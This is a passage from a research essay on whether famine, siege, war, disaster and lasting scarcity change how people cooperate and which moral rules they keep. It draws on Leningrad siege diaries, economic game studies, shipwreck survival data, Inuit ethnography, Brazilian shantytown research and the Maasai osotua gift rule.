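The word "dystrophic" was not always an insult, either. Barskova's *Self-Portrait Before Death* discusses the diary of Nikolai Byl'ev, an artist who spent that winter in the Artists' Union building with other starving artists. Byl'ev sketched a colleague with swollen legs who was chopping up an armchair for fuel, and noted what a typical dystrophic he was. He used the word as a diagnosis and applied it to himself too, remarking in the next line that his own clothes were hanging off his thin body.

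People were also hostile to the well-fed. One "blockade wife", the mistress of an official who could get her food, fled a public bath after a bony woman called out that the others might eat her. This contempt had a moral basis that contempt for the starving lacked, since people assumed that anyone so healthy was living off food that belonged to others.

There are also records of compassion. A Red Army officer took a schoolgirl, G. N. Ignatova, to the commanders' dining room, gave her his meal and sat there crying. She later heard that two of his children were in German-occupied territory. Soldiers received better rations than most civilians, so his case is weak evidence of what starving people could feel. The old woman in the macaroni queue did not get those rations, so her case is better evidence.

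The literary scholar Dmitri Likhachev, who lived through the siege, wrote that famine turned some people into heroes and others into scoundrels, with "no half measures". Yarov found that people who were selfless and kind on one occasion might have no choice but to compromise their principles on another. Dima, who gave up his lunch for his wife and then ate his daughter's millet, fits Yarov's account better than Likhachev's.

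### Why people helped some and not others

Peri's book draws on 125 diaries. For many of the diarists, the struggle to survive was less against the Germans than against the bureaucracy, thieves, neighbours and sometimes their own families. Some wrote to preserve their humanity, while others recorded every slight as their relationships broke down. The medical student Zinaida Sedel'nikova had never thought that "a hungry stomach could dictate behavior so powerfully". She was observing what hunger did to her, which doesn't mean she thought it made her behaviour right.

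In *Wartime Suffering and Survival*, the American sociologist Hass (2021) gives a less bleak account than Yarov, who describes a general breakdown. Hass argues that empathy and personal relations balanced opportunism and desperation. Much depended on social distance and on "anchors", his term for people or things, such as a child or food, with so much personal and symbolic importance that they bind someone to a community. Pavlovsky and Pavlovskaya (2023), reviewing the book in *Suffering and Survival in Besieged Leningrad*, explain that Hass treats survival as close to a zero-sum game, because food was so scarce that if one person lived, another starved. But people also needed to feel that they were still human, and Hass sees the conflict between this need and the needs of the body as the tragedy of the siege.

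If Hass is right, charity could shrink to the family without anyone adopting a new moral principle, because people had less to give and gave it to those closest to them. But closeness also creates opportunities to steal. Dima could take Lena's food because he lived with her. Kochina, meanwhile, got help from an old woman she had never met. A few words about a hungry child may have brought the two women closer, but if closeness can change that easily, it will explain almost any outcome unless we can measure it beforehand.

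Hass (2023) describes the book's conclusions as hypotheses in *Making Sense of Suffering, Soviet Politics, and the Human Condition*, a reply to critics. Studying one city can show how certain causes work, but comparisons with other places are needed to separate what is common to people under extreme pressure from what was peculiar to the Soviet Union.

### Whose testimony survives

The diarists were not a fair sample of the city. *What Do Poles Know About the Siege of Leningrad?* (Pawletko, 2021) notes that the largest group of chroniclers came from the intelligentsia, the educated class of scholars, writers and professionals. They may have had different standards from other people, or more practice in examining their consciences. To compensate, Yarov used the diaries of workers and people with little education as often as literary ones. He also warns that bedridden witnesses tended to judge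 all Leningraders by the few they met, and that people usually recorded what seemed unusual or dramatic, so the diaries may underreport ordinary kindness.

Memoirs are also biased, because people who kept strictly to the rules were unlikely to survive to write them. The World Peace Foundation's *Gendered Suffering in Famine* makes the same point about famines in general. Survivors left many confessions and accusations, but we have few first-hand accounts from people who died because they would not break a norm. Diaries partly correct for this, because some people kept writing until they died.

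Censorship pushed the record in the opposite direction. The authorities at first encouraged people to keep diaries for a history of the siege. In 1949–50 Stalin purged many of the city's wartime leaders, and the diaries disappeared into the archives. Under Khrushchev people could write about the siege again, but almost only as a story of heroism. Some diarists rewrote their wartime diaries for publication in the 1970s and 1980s. One changed "How rapidly we deteriorated" to "How rapidly our canteens deteriorated". *The Book of the Blockade*, which Ales Adamovich and Daniil Granin based on 200 recorded interviews, did not appear uncut in Russia until 2013. The heroic version still has defenders. Kantor (2020), in *Leningradets*, recalls that critics accused Yarov of being unpatriotic and falsifying history.

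These distortions weaken the evidence about conduct more than the evidence about norms. A diarist who hides an act or makes it look better shows that she expected readers to blame her for it. But if she made the change thirty years later, it may reflect the standards of those later readers. Memoirs are also useful because their writers judged the siege after years of normal meals. Most famine research lacks judgments of siege conduct by people who are fed, and memoirs come close to providing them, although official rhetoric had influenced their writers too.

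Dated entries from that winter are the best guide to what starving people thought, but they should be read with some caution. Kochina's entries about the millet and the macaroni come from before the worst months, and their neat dialogue may reflect the literary ambition that Yarov thought made many accounts less reliable. Diarists also repeated rumours because they had no newspapers, radio or post, as one of them, Maria Konoplyova, admitted. Lurid stories spread about neighbours murdering children for food, but the police arrested about 1,700 people for cannibalism, fewer than one in a thousand inhabitants. Most of those arrested were refugee women with no right to bread rations. The true number of cannibals was probably higher, but the horror in the diaries is much better evidence that the taboo survived than of how often people broke it.

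### El Fasher

The Sudanese city of El Fasher, where famine was confirmed during a siege, is one of the comparisons Hass asked for. The siege lasted more than 500 days, until the city fell in October 2025, according to the World Peace Foundation article by a nutrition researcher on the IPC's Famine Review Committee. People there apparently kept supporting one another and making sacrifices so that others could survive. The article suggests they did so because they constantly had to work together to fight the besieging forces.

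That remark is brief and tentative. It includes no figures or testimony from residents and doesn't cover which norms failed in El Fasher. At most, it gives some reason to think that mutual aid can survive a long siege. A common enemy can't fully explain this, because Leningrad had one too. One difference may be that residents of El Fasher depended on each other for defence, while most Leningraders depended on a ration card that a neighbour could steal. Hunger may also have been less extreme in El Fasher, though the article gives no death rate for the city.

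The same article distinguishes norms that people follow for fear of punishment from those they follow because they share the values behind them. People who break the second kind feel guilty even if nobody blames them. In Gaza, men who had taken great risks to reach food distribution sites and come back with nothing eventually refused to go again. Their families understood, but the men were still ashamed. Mothers there gave their own food to their young children, although medical staff urged them to eat first. Malnutrition among young children rose more slowly than expected given food supplies and sanitation, then rose sharply once more than 40 per cent of women of childbearing age were malnourished. This pattern fits the reports that mothers protected their children until they no longer could, and the evidence for it doesn't depend on what survivors choose to remember. However, a general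 worsening of the food supply that summer could account for some of the timing.

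## Do war, disaster and shortage make people less cooperative on average?

The Leningrad diaries describe a father who ate his daughter's millet and an old woman who gave up her place in a queue so that a stranger could buy macaroni. They can't show which was more typical of people under extreme pressure. For about twenty years, economists and political scientists have tried to answer that kind of question by comparing people who lived through more violence, danger or shortage with similar people who lived through less. They measure cooperation with surveys and with games played for money.

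### After a war

Bauer, Blattman and colleagues (2016), in *Can War Foster Cooperation?*, pooled data from 16 studies of war in Sierra Leone, Uganda, Burundi, Nepal, Israel and elsewhere. People who had experienced more violence scored 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations higher on a combined index of cooperation, which included joining local groups, voting and sharing money in games. This gap is small. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who had experienced more violence would be the more cooperative about 52 times in 100. The gap was wider in the games, at 0.17 to 0.18 standard deviations, and there was no gap in trust.

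Some of the best evidence comes from Sierra Leone, where a civil war between 1991 and 2002 killed more than 50,000 civilians. Bellows and Miguel surveyed over 10,000 households three to five years after it ended, and 44 per cent of respondents said that someone in their household had died in the war. People from households that had suffered violence were 6.5 percentage points more likely than others to attend community meetings. In another study, eight years after the war, 586 adults divided rewards between themselves and an anonymous partner. Direct victims of violence were 23 percentage points less selfish than other people when the partner came from their own village, but there was no comparable difference when the partner came from a distant one. Young footballers who had seen more of the war gave more to their teammates but not to their opponents, and were more likely to get yellow or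 red cards. Across all the games, violence raised generosity towards people's own group by about a quarter of a standard deviation and made almost no difference to their treatment of outsiders (0.04 standard deviations), though only four estimates concern outsiders.

The results look different in Tajikistan, where neighbours often fought each other in the civil war. More than a decade after the war, people who had suffered more violence trusted an anonymous fellow villager less, especially where the opposing sides lived close together. Yet they were more active in local groups, where they had some choice about whom they dealt with.

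All these studies compare people within a society that has been at war, so they can't show whether war made the whole society more cooperative. The results also depend on who was left to take part. Bauer and colleagues point out that attackers may target leading families, who were cooperative to begin with, and that the least cooperative people may be likelier to die or move away. Either would exaggerate the benefits of violence. In Leningrad the bias seems to have run the other way, since people who kept strictly to the rules were less likely to survive. Christopher Blattman tried to correct for this kind of bias in northern Uganda, where a rebel group, the Lord's Resistance Army, had abducted tens of thousands of young people. He started from a prewar sample, traced the survivors and adjusted for those who had died. About five years after their time with the rebels, the former abductees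 were more likely than others to vote and to be community leaders.

*Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence* (Barceló 2025), a later and much larger reanalysis of 172 studies from more than 50 countries, weakens the case for the hopeful findings. The table gives some of the average effects of wartime violence, in standard deviations. The last column covers only studies with a design close to an experiment, such as those where exposure to violence was close to random. An asterisk marks effects that are not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

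| Outcome | All studies | Studies closest to an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Joining social groups | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Altruism | 0.05* | below zero* |
| Trust in people generally | about 0* | about 0* |
| Hostility to wartime enemies | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Feeling threatened by those enemies | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Identifying with one's own group | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Trust in one's own group | 0.05 | 0.03* |

Even the effect on joining groups was no longer statistically significant when Barceló corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. It was also larger in studies that relied on people's own reports of violence than in studies that used records, so faulty memory may explain part of it. The increase in hostility to former enemies remained after both checks and showed little sign of fading over time. But Barceló found no consistent evidence that violence made people more authoritarian,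 or less tolerant of immigrants and minorities who had played no part in the war.

One of Barceló's results may make the effect of war on its victims look worse than it is. Violence seemed to lower "normative prosociality", a measure of fair behaviour, by 0.09, though only ten studies measured it and the result was not quite significant. Part of this measure comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Barceló counts accepting an unequal offer as prosocial, whereas Bauer and colleagues count rejecting an unfair offer as prosocial, because the player gives up money to punish unfairness. A study of 50 older people in Israel found that they became temporarily more willing to punish uncooperative partners, and to reward cooperative ones, during the 2006 war with Hezbollah. Bauer and colleagues' scheme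 would count the extra punishment as a gain in prosociality. Barceló's would count it as a loss, even though it could mean that war had strengthened a norm of fairness.

Researchers have also asked whether violence itself makes people more cooperative, or whether people cooperate because of the needs that violence creates. Villagers who have lost their savings depend more on their neighbours, which gives them a practical reason to join groups and share. *Does War Foster Cooperation or Parochialism?* examines Turkish conscripts, to whom most reasons of this kind do not apply. Exposure to violence made them more parochial, meaning more inclined to favour their own group, but not more cooperative. Similarly, in a donation experiment that Kibris, Pickard and Uler report in *The impact of exposure to armed conflict on altruistic and parochial preferences*, people exposed to armed conflict by chance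 gave as much as others to their own group but less to outsiders.

In the notation used for the besieged family, war changes both a villager's situation s and condition e, whereas a conscript goes home to much the same s as before. If villagers become more cooperative and conscripts don't, much of the villagers' extra cooperation is probably a sensible response to their circumstances. The preference for one's own group, however, seems to be a change in the person.

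Group membership may not fully explain that preference. *War exposure, altruism and the recalibration of welfare tradeoffs* reports that 1,521 refugees from Syria and Iraq were less generous to outsiders, men and the young than to members of their own group, women and the elderly. They saw the first three as more threatening, and exposure to war widened the gap. Perceived threat would also explain why the people of Sierra Leone treated a distant village no worse than before, since they had no reason to think of those strangers as enemies.

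### Disasters and sinking ships

Systematic research on disasters began in the United States around 1950, and the military paid for much of it to learn how civilians would react to an attack. Sociologists such as Charles Fritz and Enrico Quarantelli concluded that panic and looting are rarer than most people suppose. Officials had expected panic and aggression, according to *Altruism and its relationship to resilience during disaster*. *Avoid All the Competitive Ones*, a 2026 study of an evacuation drill, describes mass panic and selfishness as a myth that the media still spread and that still appears in emergency plans.

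After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, researchers found from interviews, observations and documents that helping was by far the most common response, although the media reported widespread antisocial behaviour (*Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*). People in emergencies also keep to many of their usual rules about whom to help. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* cites a crowd crush at a concert by The Who, where men tried to help women more often than women tried to help men, and a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club, where the elderly and infirm received more help than the able-bodied.

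The writer Rebecca Solnit studied five catastrophes, from the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 to Hurricane Katrina, and concluded that disasters reveal how generous people really are, according to *Theorizing disaster communitas*. Her cases can't support that conclusion, because they were sudden events, and in Dirks's account of famine people also help each other more at first. If we treat the first weeks of a disaster as evidence of people's true character, we need a reason not to treat the sixth month of a famine the same way.

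Shipwrecks are a harder test of cooperation, because taking a place in a lifeboat may mean that somebody else dies. When the Titanic sank in 1912, 70 per cent of the women and children survived but only 20 per cent of the men. When a torpedo sank the Lusitania three years later, women were no more likely to survive than men. Bruno Frey, David Savage and Benno Torgler compared the two ships and argued that the difference arose because the Titanic took 160 minutes to sink and the Lusitania less than 20. Torgler told Science News that people with only a couple of minutes to act fall back on instinct.

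*Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters* (Elinder and Erixson, 2012) covers 18 shipwrecks between 1852 and 2011, with over 15,000 people on board. Women were clearly more likely than men to survive on only two of the ships, the Titanic and the Birkenhead, and clearly less likely on 11. On the 16 ships that nobody had analysed before, about 18 per cent of women survived, compared with 35 per cent of men. Children seem to have had the lowest survival rate. Crew members were 19 percentage points more likely to survive than passengers. Women did no better on ships that sank slowly. This counts against Torgler's explanation, which was based on only two ships.

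Elinder and Erixson conclude that "every man for himself" best describes how people behave when their lives are at stake. Survival rates are indirect evidence of this, because they also depend on strength, swimming ability and clothing. More women than men might die even if everyone tried to help everyone equally. For this reason, Elinder and Erixson draw no conclusion from small differences in survival, but they think a gap this large shows that men seldom gave way to women.

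It is less clear that these men were breaking a norm. Elinder and Erixson mention that the idea of "women and children first" became widespread only after the Titanic sank. Seven of the 18 ships they studied sank earlier, so many passengers on them may never have expected men to let women and children go first.

When captains gave the order to save women and children first, women's chances of survival relative to men's were about 10 percentage points better. This estimate is uncertain because only five captains in the full set gave the order, but it suggests that men's conduct depended partly on whether someone in authority told them what to do and was ready to enforce it. Witnesses reported that officers on the Titanic shot at men who disobeyed. The captain of the Lusitania gave the same order without the same result. An order may therefore need time to take effect, even if time alone makes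 no difference, but there are too few ships to test this properly.

### Poor pasture and missed meals

*Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation* (Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann, 2013) used experiments with 120 livestock herders in southern Namibia to study shortage without the direct threat to life that war and shipwreck bring. Some herders lived where the land produces 400 to 800 kilograms of plant matter per hectare in a season, and others where it produces less than 100. Both groups were Nama, shared a language and religion, and lived at similar population densities. The difference in pasture came from the soil, and few people had moved between the areas, so selfish people were unlikely to have collected on the poor land.

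The herders played two games. In a public goods game, players choose how much money to keep and how much to put into a common pool, where each contribution benefits the group more than it costs the giver. Herders on poor land contributed about as much as those on good land. In the other game, called "joy of destruction", a player can pay to destroy part of another player's money and gets nothing in return. About a third of the herders did this, and those on poor land did it twice as often. *Resource Scarcity and Antisocial Behavior* (Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann, 2014), the published version of the study, reports that this difference remained after accounting for income, inequality and what players expected of each other.

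So the herders on poor land were more spiteful but no less cooperative. Players who destroyed money even tended to cooperate more in the public goods game. Prediger and colleagues suggest that herders cooperate when everyone can gain, but harm each other when there is nothing to gain and they fear falling behind. We can't learn much about sudden hunger from this work, because the herders on poor land had lived with lasting scarcity and the study compares just two areas.

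People other than poor herders are also willing to destroy money. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews experiments with this game and cites an analysis in which players destroyed money about 30 per cent of the time when they could. Much of this seems to come from fear. In one version, a player could disable the other and so prevent retaliation. In that version, 78 per cent of players attacked when the other player could do the same to them, and nobody attacked when only one player had this power. Fear doesn't explain everything, because in other studies with one-sided power, between 4 and 16 per cent still did harm.

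Secrecy also made a large difference. In the original experiment, players destroyed money 8.5 per cent of the time when the victim would know who was responsible, but nearly 40 per cent of the time when the loss could have been bad luck. These players probably expected blame, like the households that hid their grain during famines.

In some places hardship leads to much worse harm. Prediger and colleagues cite Edward Miguel's study of rural Tanzania, which found that more elderly women are murdered as "witches" after droughts and floods ruin the harvest. The killers are usually relatives, and they need not fear being shunned by their neighbours, because people seem to regard the killing as a legitimate way to protect the community. If people already believed that witches cause disasters and deserve to die, these disasters may not have changed people's moral rules or the values behind them.

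Mild hunger, at least, has little effect on generosity. *Acute hunger does not always undermine prosociality* (Häusser, Stahlecker and colleagues, 2019) reports four studies with 795 people in Germany. In two of them, students fasted overnight, and half then ate before playing games with money. In the largest study, the researchers stopped 363 people outside a cafeteria, either before or after lunch. In a dictator game, those who had not yet eaten gave away an average of €2.60 out of €6, and those who had eaten gave €2.67. When the players divided ten packets of nuts, which could have relieved their hunger at once, those who had not eaten gave away an average of 5.2 packets, and those who had eaten gave 5.4.

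Häusser and colleagues pooled the studies and found that hunger reduced generosity by about a tenth of a standard deviation when the other person had no say in the outcome, though the lower limit of that estimate was barely above zero. When the outcome depended on both players' choices, hunger made no significant difference. In a separate survey of 197 people, however, 79 per cent thought that hunger makes people more selfish, and they guessed on average that the hungry players had given only €1.96.

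These experiments changed e and left s alone, as the Minnesota starvation study did, but they changed e very little. The players knew they would eat within hours. Häusser and colleagues say their work did not cover life-threatening hunger, but they speculate that even severe hunger may not undermine generosity by itself. Overnight fasting is poor evidence for that, though it gives better reason to doubt that selfishness rises steadily from the first missed meal.

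### How far the direction of change can be predicted

Researchers nearly always study people after a war rather than during it. Half of the studies that Barceló collected measured attitudes or conduct between 4 and 22 years after the violence, with a median of 11 years. Most participants were no longer in the danger being studied. These results therefore don't conflict with the Leningrad diaries, since someone who hid food from the neighbours during a siege could be running the residents' committee ten years later. Bauer and colleagues found no sign that the effects of war on cooperation fade over time, but their finding is about the years after a war and is little evidence of how people behave during one.

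The risk to the helper probably explains much of the contrast between floods and shipwrecks. Someone who pulls a neighbour out of a flooded house usually expects to survive, while a man who gives up his seat in the last lifeboat may not. Epidemics could differ from both, because getting close enough to help someone can spread the disease. This explanation is plausible but untested, since researchers have not yet compared the same kind of help at different levels of risk across real disasters.

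We can predict cooperation better from who the other person is. When outsiders threaten a group, its members usually keep helping each other and become more hostile to those outsiders. When the threat comes from inside the group, as in Tajik villages with divided loyalties, trust between neighbours falls. Shortage can also turn neighbours into rivals, which may be why Namibian herders on poor land were more willing to destroy each other's money. People in Leningrad faced both kinds of threat at once, from the German army and from neighbours who might steal their ration cards.

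What people say and what they do can also change in different directions. In Kosovo, people who had experienced violence trusted others less but took more part in politics, according to FREE Policy Briefs (2025). A researcher who measured only one of these would misjudge how war had changed people there. In games, a player who gives more to a fellow villager may care more about the villager or may feel more strongly bound by a rule about sharing, and researchers can't tell which from the amount given.

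Even the firmest of these predictions are about averages. Violence raised generosity within people's own group by a quarter of a standard deviation, which means that a victim of violence would be more generous than someone who escaped it about 57 times in 100. The evidence gives some reason to expect that, ten years after the siege, the family in the besieged apartment house will be at least as helpful to their neighbours as people who saw less of the war, and good reason to expect that they will dislike the besiegers more. It is much less useful for predicting whether they will share their bread in the third month of the siege.

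## Do people who live with lasting scarcity have different moral rules?

People who live with lasting scarcity may see as ordinary morality what would be an emergency measure in the besieged apartment house. The games with Namibian herders recorded only what people did with money. To learn which rules people recognise, we need research that asked about them.

### Infants and old people in the Arctic

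The Netsilik, an Inuit people of Canada's Arctic coast, lived on fish, seal and caribou. They moved camp when game ran out, and sometimes starved. *Legal Concepts Among the Netsilik Eskimos of Pelly Bay* (van den Steenhoven, 1959) reports that they killed newborn girls more often than any other Inuit or related people did. Van den Steenhoven, a Dutch researcher, spent five weeks at Pelly Bay in 1957 asking people about past conflicts, with a missionary as interpreter.

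One informant told van den Steenhoven about Ogpingalik, a famous hunter and shaman. Ogpingalik and his wife had three sons and then nine girls, and he let none of the girls live. In 1913, while he was spearing fish during a very good run, he heard that his wife had given birth to a tenth girl. He finished spearing, went back to his tent and let the baby live. Van den Steenhoven attributes this to his good mood. Ogpingalik can't have been calculating about food, since one day's catch wouldn't feed a child for years. The story suggests that the Netsilik permitted a father to kill a newborn daughter but did not require it. Mothers may have had little say. When a woman called Amakajak had a daughter, her husband decided that the baby should be buried under stones. The place was almost next to the tent where ritual confined Amakajak, and she described her sorrow at hearing the baby cry.

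Parents preferred sons because sons would grow up to hunt. They believed that nursing a girl delayed the birth of the next child, who might be a boy. Chapman (1980), in *Infanticide and fertility among Eskimos*, notes that they were right about the delay, because a mother who stops breastfeeding can usually conceive sooner.

How many girls died this way is uncertain. Researchers inferred from the numbers of boys and girls in early censuses that some groups killed up to 66 per cent of their girls, and some ethnographers concluded that these groups were heading for extinction. Chapman's computer simulation indicated that a population could survive if it killed 30 per cent of its girls. He thinks the higher figures arose partly because ethnographers tended to overestimate girls' ages compared with boys'. A camp will seem short of girls if a visitor counts a thirteen-year-old girl as a woman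 but a boy of the same age as a child.

That correction doesn't apply to counts based on interviews. Knud Rasmussen's book *The Netsilik Eskimos* (1931) reports that 18 women at one camp had borne 96 children and that 38 girls had been killed. If about half the children were girls, nearly four in five girls were killed. A single camp could reach such a rate for a while even if the whole population could not.

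A surplus of men isn't proof of infanticide either. Observers in Alaska blamed infanticide for the shortage of women, but Hamilton, Seyfrit and Bellinger (1997), in *Environment and sex ratios among Alaska Natives*, found that the available data pointed to higher death rates among adult women. ggd.world's *What the Inuit teach us about Gender Equality* proposes that killing girls kept the numbers of adult men and women even, because so many men died hunting. This balance could be an effect of the practice without being anyone's reason for it. The title of Smith, Smith and colleagues (1994), *Inuit Sex-Ratio Variation*, lists population control, ethnographic error and parental manipulation as rival explanations. For the Netsilik, at least, the parents and children are named in the evidence, so the dispute is about how common the practice was, not whether it existed.

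We know more about what people thought of abandoning the old. Rasmussen, who led an expedition through the region in the early 1920s, describes an old woman called Kigtaq in *Netsilik Eskimo*, an extract from the same book. She often fell behind when her family moved camp and had to sleep out on the winter ice in a thin inner jacket. Rasmussen asked whether people thought it wicked that nobody took better care of her. A man called Samik replied that the camp was divided. Some people thought her son-in-law, Arfeq, should give her better clothes, let her ride on the sledge or at least go back for her once he had built the snow hut. Others excused him because he had only two dogs, had barely been able to get furs for his wife and children, and had to be at the seals' breathing holes early the next morning or the family would go hungry.

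Samik said that "we see no wickedness in it", because a man's wife and children are closer to him than his mother-in-law and have their lives ahead of them. He also said that nobody wished harm to old people, because "we ourselves might be old some day". So Arfeq's critics and defenders could agree that he owed Kigtaq something and disagree about whether he was able to provide it. Samik went further and called it odd that Kigtaq hung on, since by custom old people who could do no more hastened their own deaths. That custom is a rule about what the old owe their families, and the people on the besieged staircase had no such rule.

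Kigtaq's son-in-law shot her dead in about 1927. People told van den Steenhoven that she had been spitting at others and singing magic songs to kill them, and that her own daughter had asked for her to be killed. He classes the killing as the execution of a suspected sorceress and wonders whether her desolate life had driven her to sorcery. Her case is good evidence of how the Netsilik argued about neglect, but it doesn't show that they approved of killing a harmless old woman for being a burden.

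Other peoples of the far north also lived with hunger and cold, but they judged abandonment differently:

| People | What they said about helping or leaving the old |
|---|---|
| Iglulik Inuit | The family, or failing that the village, had to care for the helpless. Leaving them behind was shameful, even in hard times. |
| Caribou Inuit | The old and sick had a moral right to end their lives, and dutiful children had to help. |
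| St. Lawrence Islanders | Relatives first tried to dissuade someone who asked to die, but finally had to agree. |
| Ingalik of Alaska, who are not Inuit | A healthy family that left helpless relatives behind got a very bad name, but in starvation people thought there was no choice. |

The Iglulik left old people on the trail and walled up orphans in snow huts, yet Rasmussen's *Iglulik Eskimo* (1929) says they always thought it shameful. In their stories, the abandoned are miraculously rescued and those who left them die horribly. Here scarcity changed what people did far more than what they thought right. The Caribou Inuit seem closer to having a different rule, since Birket-Smith's *Caribou Eskimo* describes helping a parent to die as a duty. Osgood's *Ingalik* (1958) records a third view, that there was no choice. People who say this are denying that the rule against abandonment applied,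 so they don't need an exception to it.

On St. Lawrence Island, off Alaska, a person who killed a relative at the relative's own request then spent twenty days shut indoors with shaved head and eyebrows, unable to work, wash or change clothes. An islander suggested that this was a kind of punishment, according to a report by Alexander Leighton and Charles Hughes in *Arctic Cultures*, an online collection from Ethics of Suicide. When several relatives hanged someone together, none of them had to do this, apparently because no single person was responsible. The islanders evidently still treated killing as a grave matter even when they could not refuse to do it. The most common reason for asking to die was painful illness, so a shortage of food can't explain the whole custom.

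Outsiders wrote nearly all of these accounts, and some repeated hearsay. The Canadian writer John Steckley disputed such stories in a 2007 book, although Nowhere's *Growing Old with the Inuit* notes that he had never been to the Arctic. The best evidence comes from people like Samik, who defended their own camp's practice to a visitor who might disapprove.

By 1957 the killing of baby girls had ended as a social practice at Pelly Bay, though van den Steenhoven thought it might still happen if a baby was born far inland. He mainly credits the Catholic mission, which opened in 1935, and the Canadian government's family allowances for children. Among the 118 residents he counted 28 girls and 21 boys under sixteen. Old-age pensions and medical care had greatly reduced abandonment and assisted suicide, and he saw no sign that the pensions had made families less willing to help their old people.

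This suggests that the old permissions depended on conditions that money and medicine removed. Van den Steenhoven believed that even before the pensions, a hunter who left his parents behind would normally go back for them if he found game in time and had the dogs. But the mission, the money and the police all arrived within the same few decades, so we can't tell how much each contributed. In 1949 a court tried a Netsilik for helping a sick mother to die, which gave people a reason to stop the practice whether or not they approved of it. Moral judgements may also have changed more slowly than conduct. Irkowaktok, a devout Christian of 39, showed no indignation when van den Steenhoven asked him about past murders. He disapproved of one because the killer had been a worse hunter than the victim.

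### Mothers and dying babies in north-east Brazil

In the Arctic cases, somebody openly decided that a child should die. The American anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes described less deliberate child deaths on the Alto do Cruzeiro, a hillside shantytown in the sugar-growing region of north-east Brazil. She first lived there in the 1960s as a community health worker and returned in the 1980s to do research. The average woman she interviewed had been pregnant 9.5 times, had suffered 1.5 stillbirths and had lost 3.5 children. Seven in ten of the children who died were under six months old.

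In *Death Without Weeping* (1992), Scheper-Hughes argued that mothers protected themselves by not becoming attached to a baby until it seemed likely to live. They favoured babies who were active and demanding. If a baby was listless and wasted, they might conclude that it lacked the will to live and stop trying to save it, and their neighbours did not blame them. When a baby died, other women told the mother not to cry, because her tears would wet the little angel's wings and keep it from flying to heaven. Scheper-Hughes blamed starvation wages, dirty water and doctors who prescribed tranquillisers for hunger, rather than any natural callousness in the women. She also concluded that mother love takes different forms in different circumstances, and that in these circumstances it could include letting a baby die.

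Marilyn Nations and Linda-Anne Rebhun, who had worked with poor families elsewhere in north-east Brazil, answered Scheper-Hughes's earlier articles in *Angels with Wet Wings Won't Fly* (1988). They argued that she had mistaken poverty and blocked access to care for detachment. The mothers they knew went to great lengths for sick babies, taking them to traditional healers and then to clinics, where they met long queues, paperwork and contempt. A mother who has been sent away twice may not go back until her baby is dying, and the doctor may then conclude that she neglected it. They also gave a different explanation for why mothers didn't cry at funerals. If a mother believes that her tears endanger the child's journey to heaven, she is still looking after her child by holding them back, and her calm doesn't show what she feels.

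Their point about weeping is convincing, since if a rule forbids mothers to weep, dry eyes don't show a lack of grief. Their point about access can be tested, as with the besieged mother's loaf, by seeing whether a mother is glad when someone offers to help. Scheper-Hughes made such an offer in the 1960s, when she took over the care of a starving one-year-old whose mother had given up on him. The neighbours laughed at her efforts to feed a child who, they said, wanted to die. Poor access to care can't explain that reaction. But the boy lived, and Scheper-Hughes later found that he and his mother had become devoted to each other. So the detachment in this case seems to have been real but reversible.

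One boy's case can't show how common such detachment was. The two accounts also come from different towns, and could both be true of some mothers. In *No More Angel Babies on the Alto do Cruzeiro* (2013), Scheper-Hughes reported that infant deaths had fallen steeply as clean water, local health workers and cash payments to poor families reached the Alto. Women were having far fewer children and holding on to each one. This change is little help in choosing between the accounts because it fits both. Mothers no longer had to guard against a likely loss, as Scheper-Hughes would stress, and they could finally get the care that Nations and Rebhun thought they had always wanted. The change counts against any theory that generations of poverty had produced a fixed culture of indifference.

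### Giving without keeping accounts

Lasting scarcity can also make people stricter about helping each other. At Pelly Bay, people greatly resented anyone who refused them food when they were hungry. Van den Steenhoven tells of a man who found a drowned hunter's kayak and kept it from the rightful heir, the hunter's brother. The man justified this by saying that the brother had once refused him meat and that he had almost died. In another camp, two children wrecked a family's food store, and the missionary later learned that its owner had once turned away the children's hungry relatives.

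The Maasai, who herd cattle in the dry grasslands of Kenya and Tanzania, have an explicit rule about such help. Two people can form a lifelong bond called *osotua*, the Maasai word for an umbilical cord. Either may ask the other for livestock, but only when in need and only for as much as they need. The other must give it if they can do so without endangering their own family. The gift creates no debt, and neither partner keeps count. Anthropologists call such gifts need-based transfers. The Maasai do keep track of ordinary loans, called *esile*, which the borrower must repay.

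Suppose a family needs at least 64 cattle to live on. Under osotua, a herder with fewer than 64 asks his partner for just enough to reach that number, and the partner gives as much of it as he can without dropping below 64 himself. If the first herder has 60 cattle and the second has 80, the second gives four, leaving them with 64 and 76. The next year disease kills a quarter of the first man's herd, leaving him with 48. He asks for 16 and receives the 12 his partner can spare, which gives him 60 and a fair chance of recovery. If they had been keeping accounts, he would still owe four from the year before, and his partner could refuse to lend more. Or he might have repaid the four as soon as he could, and would then have had a smaller herd when the disease struck.

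Athena Aktipis, Lee Cronk and Rolando de Aguiar simulated these rules on a computer in *Risk-Pooling and Herd Survival* (2011). Pairs of herds grew a little in most years and suffered heavy losses at random. Herds survived longer with osotua transfers than with no transfers or with equally frequent transfers made regardless of need, so moving cattle did not by itself explain the benefit. Aktipis and colleagues compared osotua with esile in *Cooperation in an Uncertain World* (2016). Herds again survived longer under the need-based osotua rule, and wealth stayed more equal.

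Unpredictable losses explain most of this advantage. People who know when a cost will come can save for it or borrow and repay on time, but someone who may lose half a herd to disease next month can't plan repayment, which may fall due at the worst moment. Cronk and colleagues found a similar division among ranchers in the American Southwest, who expect neighbours to return help with routine work such as branding but not help after an injury. These ranchers are far from starving, so a need-based rule seems to be a response to a kind of risk rather than to poverty itself.

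The simulations show that the rule works if people follow it, but not that the Maasai adopted it for that reason. A herder could exploit the rule by hiding cattle and begging for more, though cattle are hard to hide and the Maasai also seem to associate osotua with restraint. When Cronk had Maasai men play an investment game for money, those told it was an osotua game gave less and expected less back than those who weren't. Under a need-based rule, it makes sense not to press gifts on people who don't need them or to expect a profit from giving, but this behavior would look like selfishness to a researcher who measured only the amounts.

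### Security in youth

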